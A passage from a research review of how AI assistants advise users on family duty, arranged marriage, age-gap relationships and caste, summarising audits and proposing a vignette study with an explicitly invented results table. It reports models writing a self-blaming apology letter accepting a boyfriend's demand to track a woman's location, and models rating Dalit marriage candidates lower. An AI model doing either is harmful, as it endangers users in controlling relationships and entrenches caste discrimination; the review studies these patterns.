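These averages may understate how much the answers shift. A move towards traditional views lowers the score on whether homosexuality is justifiable but raises it on whether parents may beat their children. These changes partly cancel out in the average unless the researcher first aligns the scales so that higher scores always mean more traditional views, or always less.

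A simple count avoids this problem. Local survey data existed for 545 combinations of message and country, and in 407 of them the label did not change the score. In the other 138, the label moved the score towards local opinion 83 times (about 15% of all combinations) and away from it 55 times (about 10%). Some of those changes are probably noise, because Claude answered each version of a message only once and its replies vary between runs.

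The judge also classified how firmly each reply took a side. In 61% of replies, Claude presented several views but leaned towards one, and in 30% it gave a clear directive. Only 3.5% deferred to the user's own culture or values. On gender and family, 80% of replies were directive and none deferred. However, that group contains only seven messages, each sent 13 times, and the published examples concern men as leaders, women's incomes and the duties of raising children. Claude was much more cautious on the group of moral questions that includes divorce, where 13% of replies were directive and 8.5% deferred. The 80% figure is therefore good evidence that Claude is firm about equality between the sexes, but not that it is usually as firm about whether to leave a marriage.

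Using Claude to judge Claude is a weakness because a model may miss a slant it shares. One human coder rescored 40 of the replies, and the two sets of scores had an average difference of less than a fifth of a point. This makes careless scoring unlikely but doesn't rule out a shared slant, because, as Pourdavood notes, the human coder also had a Western perspective. The judge also never gave a score above 9 on the ten-point scale, so it may have missed some differences among the most liberal replies.

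A more basic limitation is that the scores record the value behind the advice but not the practical part. Suppose Claude told a parent in Sweden to support his son, and told a parent in Egypt to support his son and be very careful about who else finds out. Both replies would get the same score, although only the second accounts for local danger. Pourdavood concludes that a user in Bangladesh who asks about family obligations gets the same underlying guidance as one in Sweden. The scores support this for Claude's values, but a harm judgment also includes predictions about what will happen, and nobody measured whether those changed.

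### Why the two studies disagree about labels

Several differences between the studies could explain why country labels changed the scores so much in the ten-country audit and so little in Pourdavood's test.

The audit's baseline is the easiest explanation to rule out. The American messages had no label, so a gap between them and the others might reflect only the presence of a label. But the Indian and German messages both had labels, and their average scores still differed by 1.35 points on a five-point scale.

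The choice of models could explain part of the disagreement. The audit averaged a newer Claude with GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and perhaps only the other two responded to the labels. The average score fell by nearly 1.2 points with the Indian label, so if Claude's score didn't change, the other two must have fallen by an average of nearly 1.8 points, a large shift on a scale only four points long. Someone could check this directly using the audit's published replies.

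A more serious concern is that the audit's judges knew the user's country, which could have influenced their scores for Indian advice. Pourdavood gave the judge only the survey question and the reply. The audit's Nigerian results make it less likely that knowing the country is the whole explanation, but they do not rule it out.

The difference in scales probably matters most. The audit's judges scored how far each reply favoured the individual over the family. Pourdavood's judge scored positions on survey questions, many of which, such as those on military rule or income equality, don't set the individual against the family. Even in the reply to the parent of the gay son, the score reflects whether Claude treats homosexuality as acceptable. Claude could spend three paragraphs on the grandparents' feelings for an Indian user and none for a German one without changing that score. Both findings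 could therefore be correct, with a label changing how much attention the family gets but not Claude's position on contested moral questions. Scoring one set of replies on both scales would test this.

The labels also had slightly different meanings. "I am from India" describes where someone comes from, and "I'm writing to you from India" describes where they are now. Neither study compared the two wordings.

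### Answering in a language and answering as its speaker

Developers and researchers who want culturally varied answers often tell a model, in English, to answer as a native speaker of another language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether this gives the same advice as using the language itself. They took 600 questions from an English-language advice forum, 150 each about work, friends, relationships and family. One was about how to stop a father-in-law from entering the house unannounced. Eight models answered the questions, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and several open models from Google and the Chinese company Alibaba. The study covered English and 12 other languages, including Korean, Arabic, Swedish and Spanish.

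Each model also had to choose one of three courses of action. "Confrontation" meant raising the issue directly with the other person or an authority. "Redirection" meant taking a less direct route, such as reframing the problem, finding a mediator or seeking a compromise. "Disengagement" meant delaying, withdrawing or reducing contact. The table shows how often each one was chosen, averaged over all eight models. Every row except the first is also averaged over the 12 languages.

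| How the model received and answered the question | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English question, English answer | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| Question translated out of English and back, English answer | 35.4% | 50.3% | 14.3% |
| English question, English answer as a "native speaker" | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |
| Question in the other language, English answer | 30.1% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
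| Question and answer in the other language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |

Models recommended confrontation less often when they worked in another language. Using the persona instead reduced these recommendations only about a third as much. Most of the language effect appeared when only the question was in the other language and the model answered in English. Clumsy translation does not seem to be the cause, since translating a question out of English and back made models recommend confrontation slightly more often.

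The differences were larger for family questions. Models chose confrontation for 23.6% of them when using the other language, 28.1% with the persona, and 32.7% when the question had been translated and then translated back into English. For the East Asian languages, across all topics, the figures were 23.0%, 28.0% and 33.0%. The differences were much smaller for the Germanic languages.

The choice of model mattered even more than the language. In the other languages, Google's Gemma-4-31B chose confrontation 46.3% of the time, and the smaller Gemma-4-E4B chose it 18.7% of the time. Claude was the most sensitive to language. It chose confrontation 38.4% of the time for retranslated English questions, 30.4% with the persona and 19.3% in the other languages. This fits the audit's finding that Claude's advice was slightly more collectivist in the local language than in English. Claude's small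 response to country labels therefore doesn't prove that nothing about the user's background affects its advice. Two of the eight models, both from the Gemma family, were marginally less confrontational with the persona than in the other languages.

"Confrontation" is a misleadingly harsh name for what the models chose. Under this definition, a daughter confronts her parents even if she calmly tells them she does not want to marry the man they found, and she uses redirection if she asks an aunt to tell them. She refuses the marriage either way, so the categories describe how people deal with conflict more than whose interests come first.

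Won and Hu also found that open-ended persona answers contained more warm and sociable words but less help with planning a conversation, anticipating consequences or seeing the problem differently. In one example, a user's boyfriend always replies "I didn't mean to" when she criticises him. GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested words that explained her hurt and expressed hope of improving the relationship. When answering as a "native Korean speaker", it told her to demand that he take responsibility.

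Won and Hu stress that neither answer shows what Korean people would advise. The questions came from an English-language forum, and no Korean speakers judged the replies. The study shows that the two methods give different results, but not which one is closer to what any real community would advise. A developer who tests an assistant with English personas and then releases it in Korea has not tested what Korean users will get.

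Other research suggests that models do not adopt a whole set of local norms when the language changes. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, Powdthavee (2026) had six leading models rate the acceptability of various acts in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali. Ratings differed more between languages when a scenario hinted at unreliable institutions than when it described an ordinary personal dilemma. But the study's main planned comparison, between hinting at those problems and stating them outright, was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The scenarios most relevant to family duty were about favouring relatives over better-qualified people. In two versions of these, average ratings were almost identical across the nine languages, with a standard deviation of only 0.04 to 0.05 on a five-point scale.

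### Worse advice in some languages

Language can affect the quality of advice as well as what it recommends. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice based on real chatbot conversations and translated them from English into Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. Five small and medium-sized open models answered each request ten times in each language, and an LLM judge rated the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as completeness, accuracy and practicality. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew scored consistently lower than those in English, Chinese and Portuguese.

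To check whether the judge just preferred English text, Jain and Chopra translated some English answers into Hindi and some Hindi answers into English. The answers first written in English still scored higher, even when the judge read them in Hindi. This is good evidence that the models wrote worse advice in Hindi. The gap is not inevitable, because the model Sarvam-M did well in both languages after its Indian developer had trained it further for Indian users.

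The requests covered subjects such as health, investing and business, but none was about marriage or parents. All five models were much weaker than today's leading ones. Still, if similar gaps exist in family advice, a Hindi-speaking woman who asks about an arranged match could get a vaguer answer than an English-speaking woman in the same city, regardless of any difference in values.

Jain and Chopra also asked a judge to guess the culture behind each answer from an English translation. The judge usually picked the culture associated with the original language. This suggests that language brings some cultural context with it, but the test may overstate the link because the judge had to choose one of six cultures and could not answer "none". At least one request was also not culturally neutral, because it gave a house price in lakhs, an Indian unit equal to 100,000.

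### Whether Chinese models hold Chinese values

If training text and company culture determine a model's values, models made in China should answer more like Chinese people. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* with ten Chinese and ten American models. The models answered a questionnaire about moral principles and 19 World Values Survey questions about whether acts such as divorce, abortion and casual sex are justifiable. The researchers tested them in English and in Chinese. They told the models they were Chinese, told them they were American, or didn't mention nationality. Each model answered 20 times in every condition.

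The researchers then compared the models' answers with those of thousands of Chinese and American people, using a similarity score that runs from −1 to 1. On the World Values Survey questions, the models scored about 0.30 higher on similarity to Americans than to Chinese people. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for models made in China. Prompting in Chinese or assigning a Chinese identity moved the answers in the expected direction, but only by about 0.04 each.

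A few questions accounted for much of the gap. Compared with the Chinese respondents, models and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex and less accepting of hitting children or of claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. The question about divorce contributed only a little. None of the 19 questions concerned who should choose a spouse or care for ageing parents, so the results are weak evidence that a Chinese model gives American-style advice about a widowed father.

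Oddly, the average Chinese answers on the moral questionnaire were slightly more similar to individual Americans' answers than to those of individual Chinese people. This tilt toward American answers was much stronger in all 20 models, so the finding still holds, but the result is a reminder that people within a country often disagree with one another.

Chinese and American models did differ on surrogacy. In *C-VARC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025) built a collection of 257,609 short moral rules around China's official "core socialist values". To help check the rules, they gave seven models 35 scenarios about surrogacy. Each scenario had one option based on a rule from the collection that surrogacy is unethical, one based on a more favourable rule from a mainly Western source, and a distractor. The three Chinese models chose the disapproving option 79% to 99% of the time, compared with 53%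 to 66% for the four American models. Five Chinese annotators averaged 96%. One of the Chinese models, Qwen2.5-72B, also generated the scenarios, which may have helped it. Still, the gap is wide enough to show that a model's origin can matter on particular topics.

Wu and colleagues also generated 404,505 dilemmas from pairs of conflicting rules and tested 17 models on 10,998 of them. On 65% of these, at least two models gave conflicting answers. In one published example, a child's wishes conflict with the parents' authority to decide. Answers from the Chinese models Qwen, Doubao and DeepSeek favored the child, as did those from GPT-4o and Llama. Answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo favored the parents. This is the opposite of what one would expect if Chinese models were collectivist and Claude were individualist.

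Another example concerns what the researchers call domestic responsibility, a duty to help fellow citizens before foreigners. Llama, GPT-4o, Doubao and Qwen put fellow citizens first, while Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini favoured equal treatment, so the models again did not divide by country. But the researchers picked these two dilemmas as illustrations, and the family one is about a child rather than an adult choosing a spouse. The answers contradict a simple national stereotype, but they do not establish how either country's models treat family authority in general.

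### What an assistant can learn from a name

Users who never mention a country may still reveal their name, for example by asking for help with an email. Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Presumed Cultural Identity*, cite an OpenAI analysis in which the user's name was the most common single item in ChatGPT's stored memories. To see what models do with this information, they tested 900 first names from 30 countries on four open models, with a smaller test of GPT-4o-mini. They put "My name is..." before questions about food, clothing, traditions and rituals, and an LLM judge decided whether each answer favoured a particular country's culture. They then subtracted how often this happened without a name:

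name effect = share of answers favouring the culture with the name − share favouring it without the name.

Korean and Russian names had some of the largest effects, raising the share of answers from Meta's Llama that favoured the matching culture by 40 to 50 percentage points. Irish, Brazilian and Filipino names had little or even a negative effect on several models. Questions containing the word "tradition" produced especially strong effects, and Pawar and colleagues warn that "family" can do the same. That is a concern here because people who ask about an arranged match or an ageing parent can hardly avoid mentioning family.

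Names shared by several countries show how crude these guesses can be. The models associated "Maria" most strongly with Mexico (11.5%), then with the United States and Italy (about 9% each), and hardly with Portugal (0.8%). "James" scored about 12% for the United States and 0.6% for Canada. "Ali" scored 7.3% for Türkiye, 4.7% for Iran, 3.5% for Morocco and 2.2% for Egypt. Marriage laws and customs differ considerably among these last four countries.

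This study shows that models can adjust their answers to a user's presumed culture when the user has said nothing about it. But the models were small and nobody asked them for family advice, so a name that changes a breakfast suggestion may not change advice about a marriage.

### Inferring one user's culture

How much an assistant can infer from a user's country depends on the question. Nearly all Chinese respondents to the World Values Survey supported the duty to care for ageing parents, so an assistant that assumed this of a Chinese user would usually be right. German respondents were so divided that knowing a user is German is almost no help in guessing their view. For an Indian bride, her region is more informative than her country.

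Even a large majority in a national survey can mislead, because people who ask for advice are not a random sample of the country. Most Nigerian respondents rejected divorce, but a Nigerian woman who asks an assistant whether to leave her husband is already considering it. She may also be asking a machine because she knows what her relatives would say, and repeating the majority view would tell her nothing new.

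Language and names are even weaker clues. A message in English could come from Lagos, Delhi or Leeds, and a woman with a Korean name may have grown up in Toronto. Users have trouble noticing these mistakes because each sees only one reply and can't tell that a different name would have changed it. Pawar and colleagues therefore recommend that models state their assumptions so that users can correct them.

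Knowing a user's country helps an assistant more with facts than with values. The assistant can use it to work out which laws on divorce or parental support may apply and whether professional care for an elderly father is likely to be available, but not whether his daughter wants to live near him. With the 27-year-old who has a proposed match, the assistant would learn more by asking whether her parents would accept a refusal than from her nationality, language and name.

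## Age-gap relationships: what is known and what has not been tested

No published study appears to have tested how AI assistants judge relationships between adults of very different ages. Researchers could test this by sending the same request several times, changing only the couple's ages, and comparing the replies. They have already run similar tests that varied countries, languages and names. Without one that varies ages, nobody knows whether assistants are too suspicious of older partners, too relaxed about them, or inconsistent.

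Results on arranged marriage can't be used to infer how assistants advise on age gaps. In the usual arranged-marriage dilemma, the family wants the match and the user hesitates, whereas in an age-gap dilemma the user often wants the relationship and the family objects. An assistant that always puts the user's wishes first would support both users. One that gives most weight to pressure on the user might support the first but warn the second against her boyfriend, even though both assistants would give the same advice in a study of arranged marriage.

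### The nearest evidence on assistants

In *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), van Nuenen gave 11,565 posts from Reddit's relationship-advice forum to four small models and compared each reply with a top-voted human comment. In one post, the older partner depended on the relationship for a visa. The top comment called the man manipulative, pointed out that he had been an adult dating a teenager, and told the poster to leave. GPT-4.1-nano thanked the poster for an honest reflection and treated the problem as a clash of values.

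However, the models may not have known the ages, because van Nuenen left out the posts' titles, where this forum's users put such details. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Botzer, Gu and Weninger, 2021) reports that the forum's guidelines required posters to state their age and gender in the title, and the paper's example also gives the partner's. If the rule still applied, human commenters saw both ages in the title, while the models saw them only if the poster repeated them in the text.

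Across all the posts, the models were less likely than the forum to recommend leaving. Words such as "leave" and "divorce" made up 58% of the leave-or-stay vocabulary in the top comments and 20% to 40% in the models' replies. On 153 posts where most commenters favoured leaving, these words made up 87% of that vocabulary in the top comments and 34% to 57% in the models' replies. The models' advice therefore changed in more serious cases, and the forum's voters are unusually quick to recommend a breakup. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of age.

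The startup Opper runs a website where anyone can put multiple-choice questions to many models, and two of its polls are about age gaps. In *For two legal adults, is there any age gap that is inappropriate*, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered yes, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast answered no. The disagreement was partly about wording, because Claude accepted that a large gap makes abuse more likely but took the question to be whether a gap is wrong in itself. In *Is a consensual romantic relationship between a 18 yo and 32 yo*, all six models approved of a relationship between two men of those ages.

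That couple would fail a familiar rule of thumb, which *Mental Age Compatibility* (2021) gives as a minimum partner age of half one's own age plus seven. For a 32-year-old, the minimum is 32 ÷ 2 + 7 = 23. But the rule is only a social convention, and the polls are weak evidence about advice. The website's creator explains in *Show HN* that models can read one another's reasoning and change their votes, so six matching votes are not six independent opinions. The votes also don't show whether a model would have asked the 18-year-old anything before approving.

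### How large age differences usually are

An age-gap relationship is one between two adults whose ages differ by more than is usual where they live. *Measuring age differences among different-sex couples* (2022) compared the ages of current partners using census and survey data from 130 countries. It found that men were on average 4.2 years older than their wives or live-in partners. Regional averages ranged from 2.2 years in North America to 8.6 in sub-Saharan Africa. The national figures below come from Pew Research Center's *Globally, women are younger than their male partners*.

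| Population | Average number of years by which the man is older |
|---|---|
| Gambia | 14.5 |
| Guinea | 13.5 |
| Nigeria, Muslims | 13.0 |
| Mali | 12.9 |
| Nigeria, Christians | 9.2 |
| United States | 2.2 |
| China | 2.2 |
| Czech Republic | 2.0 |

A 13-year age gap would be unusual in Chicago or Beijing but is average among Muslim couples in Nigeria. China and the United States have the same average age gap, although researchers usually treat China as collectivist and the United States as individualist. This is another reason not to predict advice on age gaps from advice on family duty.

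Large age gaps are also more common in some kinds of couples than in others. *Age-heterogamous partnerships* (Silva and Percheski, 2024) examined 3.36 million American couples who lived together. The partners were at least eight years apart in 13% of marriages between a man and a woman, but in 26% of those where either spouse had been married before. The share was about 23% for married female couples and nearly a third for male couples. An assistant that warned every couple with a gap of at least eight years would therefore warn male couples more than twice as often as married couples of a man and a woman.

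Gaps also tend to be larger when people meet later in life. *Romantic age gaps evolve over time, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2025) reports on a study of nearly 36,000 people aged 50 and over in 28 European countries and Israel. Men who started their relationship young typically had a partner about three years younger, while some who started late in life had partners nearly ten years younger. Men and women in the same country may also prefer different age gaps. Among unmarried Japanese people who hoped to marry, 22% of men but 6% of women preferred a difference of seven years or more, according to *Fish in the sea*.

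Large age gaps have become less common in some places. In the United States, the share of marriages with a husband at least eight years older fell from 12.8% in 1960 to 9.3% in 2000, according to figures that Silva and Percheski cite. N-IUSSP's *Modest changes in spousal age differences over time in sub-Saharan Africa* reports that gaps narrowed slowly between 1980 and 2020, based on data from more than 920,000 married women in 34 countries.

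These changes in behaviour don't show whether younger generations disapprove of age gaps more than their parents did. The evidence on that is mostly anecdotal. In Autostraddle's *Cage Match*, for example, advice columnists answered someone whose girlfriend had been unsettled by TikTok videos criticising such couples. One columnist replied that the relationship was none of TikTok's business if close friends and family saw no red flags.

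### Disapproval and harm

Observers often object to age gaps for two reasons that are easy to confuse. Writing in Western News, the media scholar Tiara Sukhan summarises psychological research in which people tended to think that the older partner gains more from the relationship. Sukhan links this to a belief that younger partners are easier to manipulate. But one partner can gain more without manipulating the other, and neither belief is evidence about a particular couple. People sometimes assume instead that the younger partner is after money.

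Reddit could provide much better evidence on human disapproval. Botzer and colleagues used a trained classifier to label top comments on about 666,000 posts from two relationship forums as favourable or unfavourable to the poster. On the relationship-advice forum, each extra year of the poster's age raised the odds of an unfavourable judgment by about 0.6%, and being male raised them by about 35%. They did not analyse the age gap between partners, although many post titles contained enough information to do so.

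Separation is the most common measure of how age-gap relationships turn out. Silva and Percheski cite earlier work showing that couples with large gaps, both same-sex and different-sex, are more likely to break up. The gap itself may not be the cause. Large gaps are much more common after an earlier marriage, and people who remarry may have children, debts or former spouses to deal with. Disapproving relatives could also strain a couple who would otherwise have been content.

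PsyPost reports on a study of 3,622 American couples by the sociologists Paula England, Paul Allison and Liana Sayer, which found that an age difference had the same effect on men's and women's likelihood of divorcing. The younger partner tended to be the one who ended the marriage. This is evidence against the view that younger spouses are generally trapped, although divorce figures miss the people who could not leave. A breakup is also not always a harm, since leaving a bad relationship may be the best outcome available.

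Some research looks at women's control over their own lives. *Spousal age differences and women's contraceptive use in sub-Saharan Africa* used surveys from 29 countries and found that women with much older husbands were less likely to use contraception, though the pattern varied between countries. Older husbands may be making the decision, but women with more schooling also tend to have smaller age gaps, as N-IUSSP notes, and schooling could itself affect contraceptive use. The finding is still a useful warning that an age gap can be locally normal and accompany disadvantages.

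### Age as a clue to dependence

*An age gap can also mean a power gap*, from the consent education campaign Teach Us Consent, argues that an older partner may have more experience and money, which can make it harder for the other person to object or leave. The campaign adds that age gaps are not automatically bad. Critics of large gaps rarely claim that the age difference itself causes harm.

Among married Americans, a large age gap is a poor guide to whether a couple's incomes are unequal. Silva and Percheski counted a couple as unequal if one partner's share of household income was at least 60% or at most 40%. By that measure, 75.5% of husbands and wives with a large age gap had unequal incomes, compared with 74.1% of those without one. The difference was larger for unmarried men and women living together (71.4% against 65.5%). These figures don't distinguish a couple aged 58 and 50 from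 one aged 27 and 19, or show whether the poorer partner could afford to leave.

The argument for caution is stronger when one partner is very young. A 19-year-old is less likely to have savings, a tenancy or an earlier relationship to compare with this one. People in controlling relationships may also not recognise the control, but they can easily give both partners' ages. It is therefore sensible to ask about money, housing and friends when the gap is large, but the answers should count for more than the gap.

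An assistant can also respond to signs of control without knowing either person's age. An adviser who looks only for an age gap would miss control between partners of the same age. *Same violence, different answer* (Chang, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch, 2026) tested seven models on an invented request from a woman who had refused to let her boyfriend track her location and wanted help with a letter apologising and accepting all the blame. The models received versions in nine languages, none of which gave either person's age. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never wrote the letter. The other five refused more than three times as often in English as in Chinese.

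### When one person is a minor

People can reasonably disagree about an age gap only when both people in the relationship are adults. The law and developers' rules treat a sexual relationship between an adult and a child as abuse, however common large gaps are locally. The legal age of consent varies, from 16 to 18 in American states, but an assistant should not weigh a child's wishes against an adult's as if they were two dating preferences.

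Research on minors also has a different purpose, which is to detect abuse. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) tested whether trained models could estimate the danger in conversations between predators and their targets. The models made more errors when the risk was severe, and severe risk did not always involve explicit sexual language. Success at this task would not show whether a model gives a 30-year-old sensible advice about a partner of 50.

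Some statistics on age gaps combine minors and adults. *Sexual Behaviour of Men and Women within Age-Disparate Partnerships in South Africa* found that 41% of young women's current partnerships were with someone at least five years older, but the women were aged 16 to 24. Users' descriptions can also obscure that a relationship began when one partner was a minor. If a 19-year-old says she has been with a 34-year-old for three years, the relationship began when she was 16. An assistant that considers only the current age gap would overlook her age at the start, which is the most important fact in the message.

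### Whether models share younger people's values

The best-known indirect evidence is now historical. Liu, Maturi and colleagues (2024), in *The Generation Gap*, put World Values Survey questions to six models, including two versions of GPT-3.5, and compared the answers with those of six age groups in each of 62 countries. For each of 13 areas of values, they ranked the age groups from 1 (closest to the model) to 6 (furthest away). They then fitted a straight line:

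rank ≈ *β* + *α* × age group,

where the age groups run from 1 (18 to 24) to 6 (65 and over). A positive *α* means that the model is closer to younger people. For the United States, it was positive in most areas. The pattern was less clear for Ethiopia and Nigeria.

However, *α* measures only the rank order of the distances, so it is exactly 1 whenever the youngest group is closest and each older group is further away, even if the differences are tiny. Telling ChatGPT to answer as someone of a particular age and country did not bring its answers closer to that group's in eight of the 13 areas. The World Values Survey also has no question about age differences between partners. Young Americans might be more relaxed than their grandparents about sex outside marriage but more suspicious of a 45-year-old who dates a 20-year-old, so a model that shared their values could be either more or less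 accepting of age gaps.

*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) had models judge who was in the wrong in everyday conflicts and conveyed the user's age group in several ways. The average results for different age groups never differed by more than 0.019. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that models had a small but fairly consistent tendency to let younger people follow personal preferences and to use more language about respect and cultural expectations with older people. If this carried over to romance, an assistant might give a 22-year-old more freedom than her 50-year-old partner, but neither study tested that.

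### A test that would settle the question

No vignette study has tested how AI assistants advise on age gaps. In such a study, researchers write a short invented case and change one detail at a time. *Sima AIunty* (2026) did this for matchmaking, varying caste and income while keeping everything else the same. A study of age gaps could vary a message from the younger partner as follows.

| Detail | Versions |
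|---|---|
| Younger partner's age | 20, 30 or 45 |
| Age difference | 2, 12 or 25 years |
| Sexes | Older man and younger woman; older woman and younger man; two men; two women |
| Younger partner's finances | Not mentioned; independent; dependent on the partner |
| Country label | None; United States; China; Nigeria |

Using every combination gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 4 = 432 messages, and ten replies to each would make 4,320 per model. The youngest user is 20, so a relationship that has lasted a year cannot have begun before 18. Age gaps should be compared only within one country and one kind of couple, because replies to gay users in Nigeria will probably include legal warnings at any age.

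The first message in a pair might read, "I'm 20 and my boyfriend is 22. We've been together for a year and he wants me to move into his flat. My parents think it's a bad idea. What should I do?" The second would change only the boyfriend's age, to 45. Further versions could add either "I have a steady job and would keep my own flat" or "He already pays my rent and living costs".

Researchers would score the verdict, the warnings and the questions in each reply separately. The verdict is whether the assistant favours moving in, waiting, refusing or leaving the decision to her. The warnings are the risks it mentions, and whether it bases them on the boyfriend's age or on something she has written. The questions are those it asks before advising, such as whether she could afford to move out again. Separate scores matter because Chang and colleagues found that a model can criticise a partner's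 demand and then write a letter agreeing to it.

Suppose that a model warned about dependence at the following rates. The numbers are invented.

| Her finances | Boyfriend is 22 | Boyfriend is 45 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Independent | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Dependent on him | 75% | 85% | 10 points |

This model would be using age to estimate her finances, then relying on it much less once she supplied the facts, with the difference falling by 50 points, from 60 to 10. If the difference stayed at 60 points in every row, the model would be treating the age gap itself as a problem. If it were zero in every row, the ages would have no effect on the model's answers. The first pattern is the easiest to defend because it treats a large gap as a reason for concern that better information can remove.

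Human raters should score the replies with the ages and country blanked out. A separate group of people in the three countries should say what they would advise. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) explains that people in such studies need to rate only a well-chosen sample of the vignettes. Models simulating older or younger respondents would be a poor substitute, because in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (2026), two of three models reversed the real difference in loneliness between age groups in at least two countries. Having real people answer the same messages would also avoid the mismatched survey questions of the ten-country audit.

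## When models reproduce local marriage hierarchies

Jeripity Venkata complained that AI assistants give individualist advice to people whose societies put family first. An assistant that corrected this by following local custom could make the opposite mistake and repeat a society's inequalities as if everyone there had agreed to them. Suppose the 27-year-old woman preferred a colleague from a caste her relatives look down on. Telling her he was a poor match would suit her relatives, but it would be unfair to him and might not reflect her own views.

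Caste, a South Asian system of hereditary groups, is the best-studied example. The traditional ranking runs from Brahmins (priests and teachers) through Kshatriyas (rulers and warriors) and Vaishyas (traders) to Shudras (labourers). Dalits, whom other castes treated as "untouchable", are outside these four groups and ranked below them. Indian law makes untouchability a crime, but caste still governs most marriages. *Sima AIunty* (Naik, Kar and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey figure that only about 5% of Indian marriages in 2012 were between castes.

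### The caste audit of matchmaking

Naik and colleagues tested whether language models rank possible spouses by caste. They took 200 real profiles from the Indian matrimonial website Shaadi.com, half of men and half of women, with details such as age, education, profession and diet. They made 25 versions of each profile, changing only caste and income, to cover every combination of five castes and five income brackets. The resulting 5,000 profiles included Dalit and Brahmin candidates who were identical apart from caste.

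The models were GPT-5-nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4, a very small version of Qwen, and BharatGPT, an Indian model built for Indian languages. The prompt asked the model to take the point of view of a 25-year-old of a stated caste "who is open to love but comes from a traditional family" and rate a candidate of the other sex from 1 to 10 on social acceptance, cultural compatibility and marital stability. The viewpoints also covered all five castes, so each model had 25,000 pairings to rate.

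The table shows how many points GPT-5-nano took off for caste and for income. The caste columns compare a Dalit candidate with a Brahmin one, both rated from a Brahmin's viewpoint. The income columns compare the lowest bracket (200,000 to 400,000 rupees a year) with the highest (5 to 7.5 million).

| Rating | Caste, man rating women | Caste, woman rating men | Income, men rating women | Income, women rating men |
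|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social acceptance | 3.31 | 4.07 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| Cultural compatibility | 2.42 | 2.93 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Marital stability | 1.63 | 2.15 | 0.61 | 1.11 |

Most of the caste penalty came from marrying outside the caste. From a Brahmin man's viewpoint, a Kshatriya woman, only one step down, scored 2.68 points lower on social acceptance than a Brahmin woman. But the ratings also followed the hierarchy. Naik and colleagues arranged the five castes in every distinct order and checked which order best explained how ratings fell with distance. The traditional order came first or second in 25 of 30 tests. When two candidates were equally far from the evaluator's caste, the models preferred the higher-caste candidate in 88 of 120 comparisons.

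Gemini's ratings differed most by caste. It also favoured couples in which the man had the higher caste, by 0.20 to 0.64 points, and GPT-5-nano did the same to a lesser degree. This matches an old Brahmanical rule that tolerated such marriages and condemned the reverse. Qwen did not rate couples higher for marrying within a caste, but it rated Dalits lower on acceptance and compatibility. BharatGPT mostly gave lower ratings when it took a Dalit's viewpoint. Its Indian training did not remove caste from its ratings, although the model is too small to show what a large Indian model would do.

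The audit's main weakness is that its prompt names the evaluator's caste and mentions a traditional family, which comes close to asking for a caste-conscious answer. The researchers did not test a version without the evaluator's caste, so the results do not show that a model would treat someone less favorably because of caste unprompted.

The researchers tried telling Llama and BharatGPT to ignore caste and refuse biased viewpoints. Llama's average gap between same-caste and mixed matches fell by about a third, from 1.61 to 1.08 points for men's viewpoints and from 1.41 to 0.93 for women's. BharatGPT's fell from 0.53 to 0.16 for women's viewpoints and did not improve for men's. However, the rest of the prompt contradicted these instructions by still asking for the view of someone from a particular caste and a traditional family. The remaining gap could therefore reflect learned bias or the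 models following that request.

### Why an accurate rating can be bad advice

The models' low ratings for the social acceptance of marriages between castes may be accurate, since these marriages are rare and many families oppose them. Nobody has compared the ratings with the reactions of real families, but even an accurate rating could be harmful as advice.

The prediction becomes a problem when someone uses it to rank people. For example, two men might both score 8 for compatibility and 8 for stability, while one scores 9 for social acceptance and the other, a Dalit, scores 4. Their averages are 8.3 and 6.7, so an app that sorted candidates by average score would put the Dalit man lower. Other people's prejudice would lower his score just as a bad temper would. The prediction is only one of the facts needed to judge harm, but averaging turns it into a verdict without anyone deciding how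 much the relatives' prejudice should count.

The prompt named "Social Acceptance" without defining it, so a model could easily confuse what relatives would think with whether the match was respectable. A user who sees only the number cannot tell which question the model answered.

Rankings could also help keep the prediction true. If an app shows Dalit candidates to fewer people, fewer mixed-caste couples will meet, and families will see fewer examples that might change their minds. Naik and colleagues raise this possibility, but they did not study a working matchmaking service.

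### Married, single and childless people in generated text

Models can repeat marriage norms even when nobody asks them to judge a match. In *Purdah and Patriarchy*, Rinki, Raj and colleagues (2025) had a model write stories, to-do lists and descriptions of hobbies and values for invented people. These people varied by religion (Hindu or Muslim), gender (male or female), marital status (married, single, divorced or widowed) and number of children (none, one or many). The model wrote in ten South Asian languages, of which six were Indo-Aryan, such as Hindi and Bengali, and four were Dravidian, such as Tamil and Telugu. The researchers translated all 100,800 texts into English and searched them for 923 words that they had linked to South Asian stereotypes about gender, religion, marriage and children.

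Their bias score adds up the following quantity for every listed word *t*:

(share of the text made up of *t*) × [1 + log((*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1))],

where *N* is the number of combinations of person and task, and *n* is the number of those combinations in which the word appears. A word therefore counts for more if it is frequent in texts about one kind of person and rare elsewhere. The list includes favourable words as well as hostile ones, so a high score means that a text contains many of the listed words, not that it is insulting.

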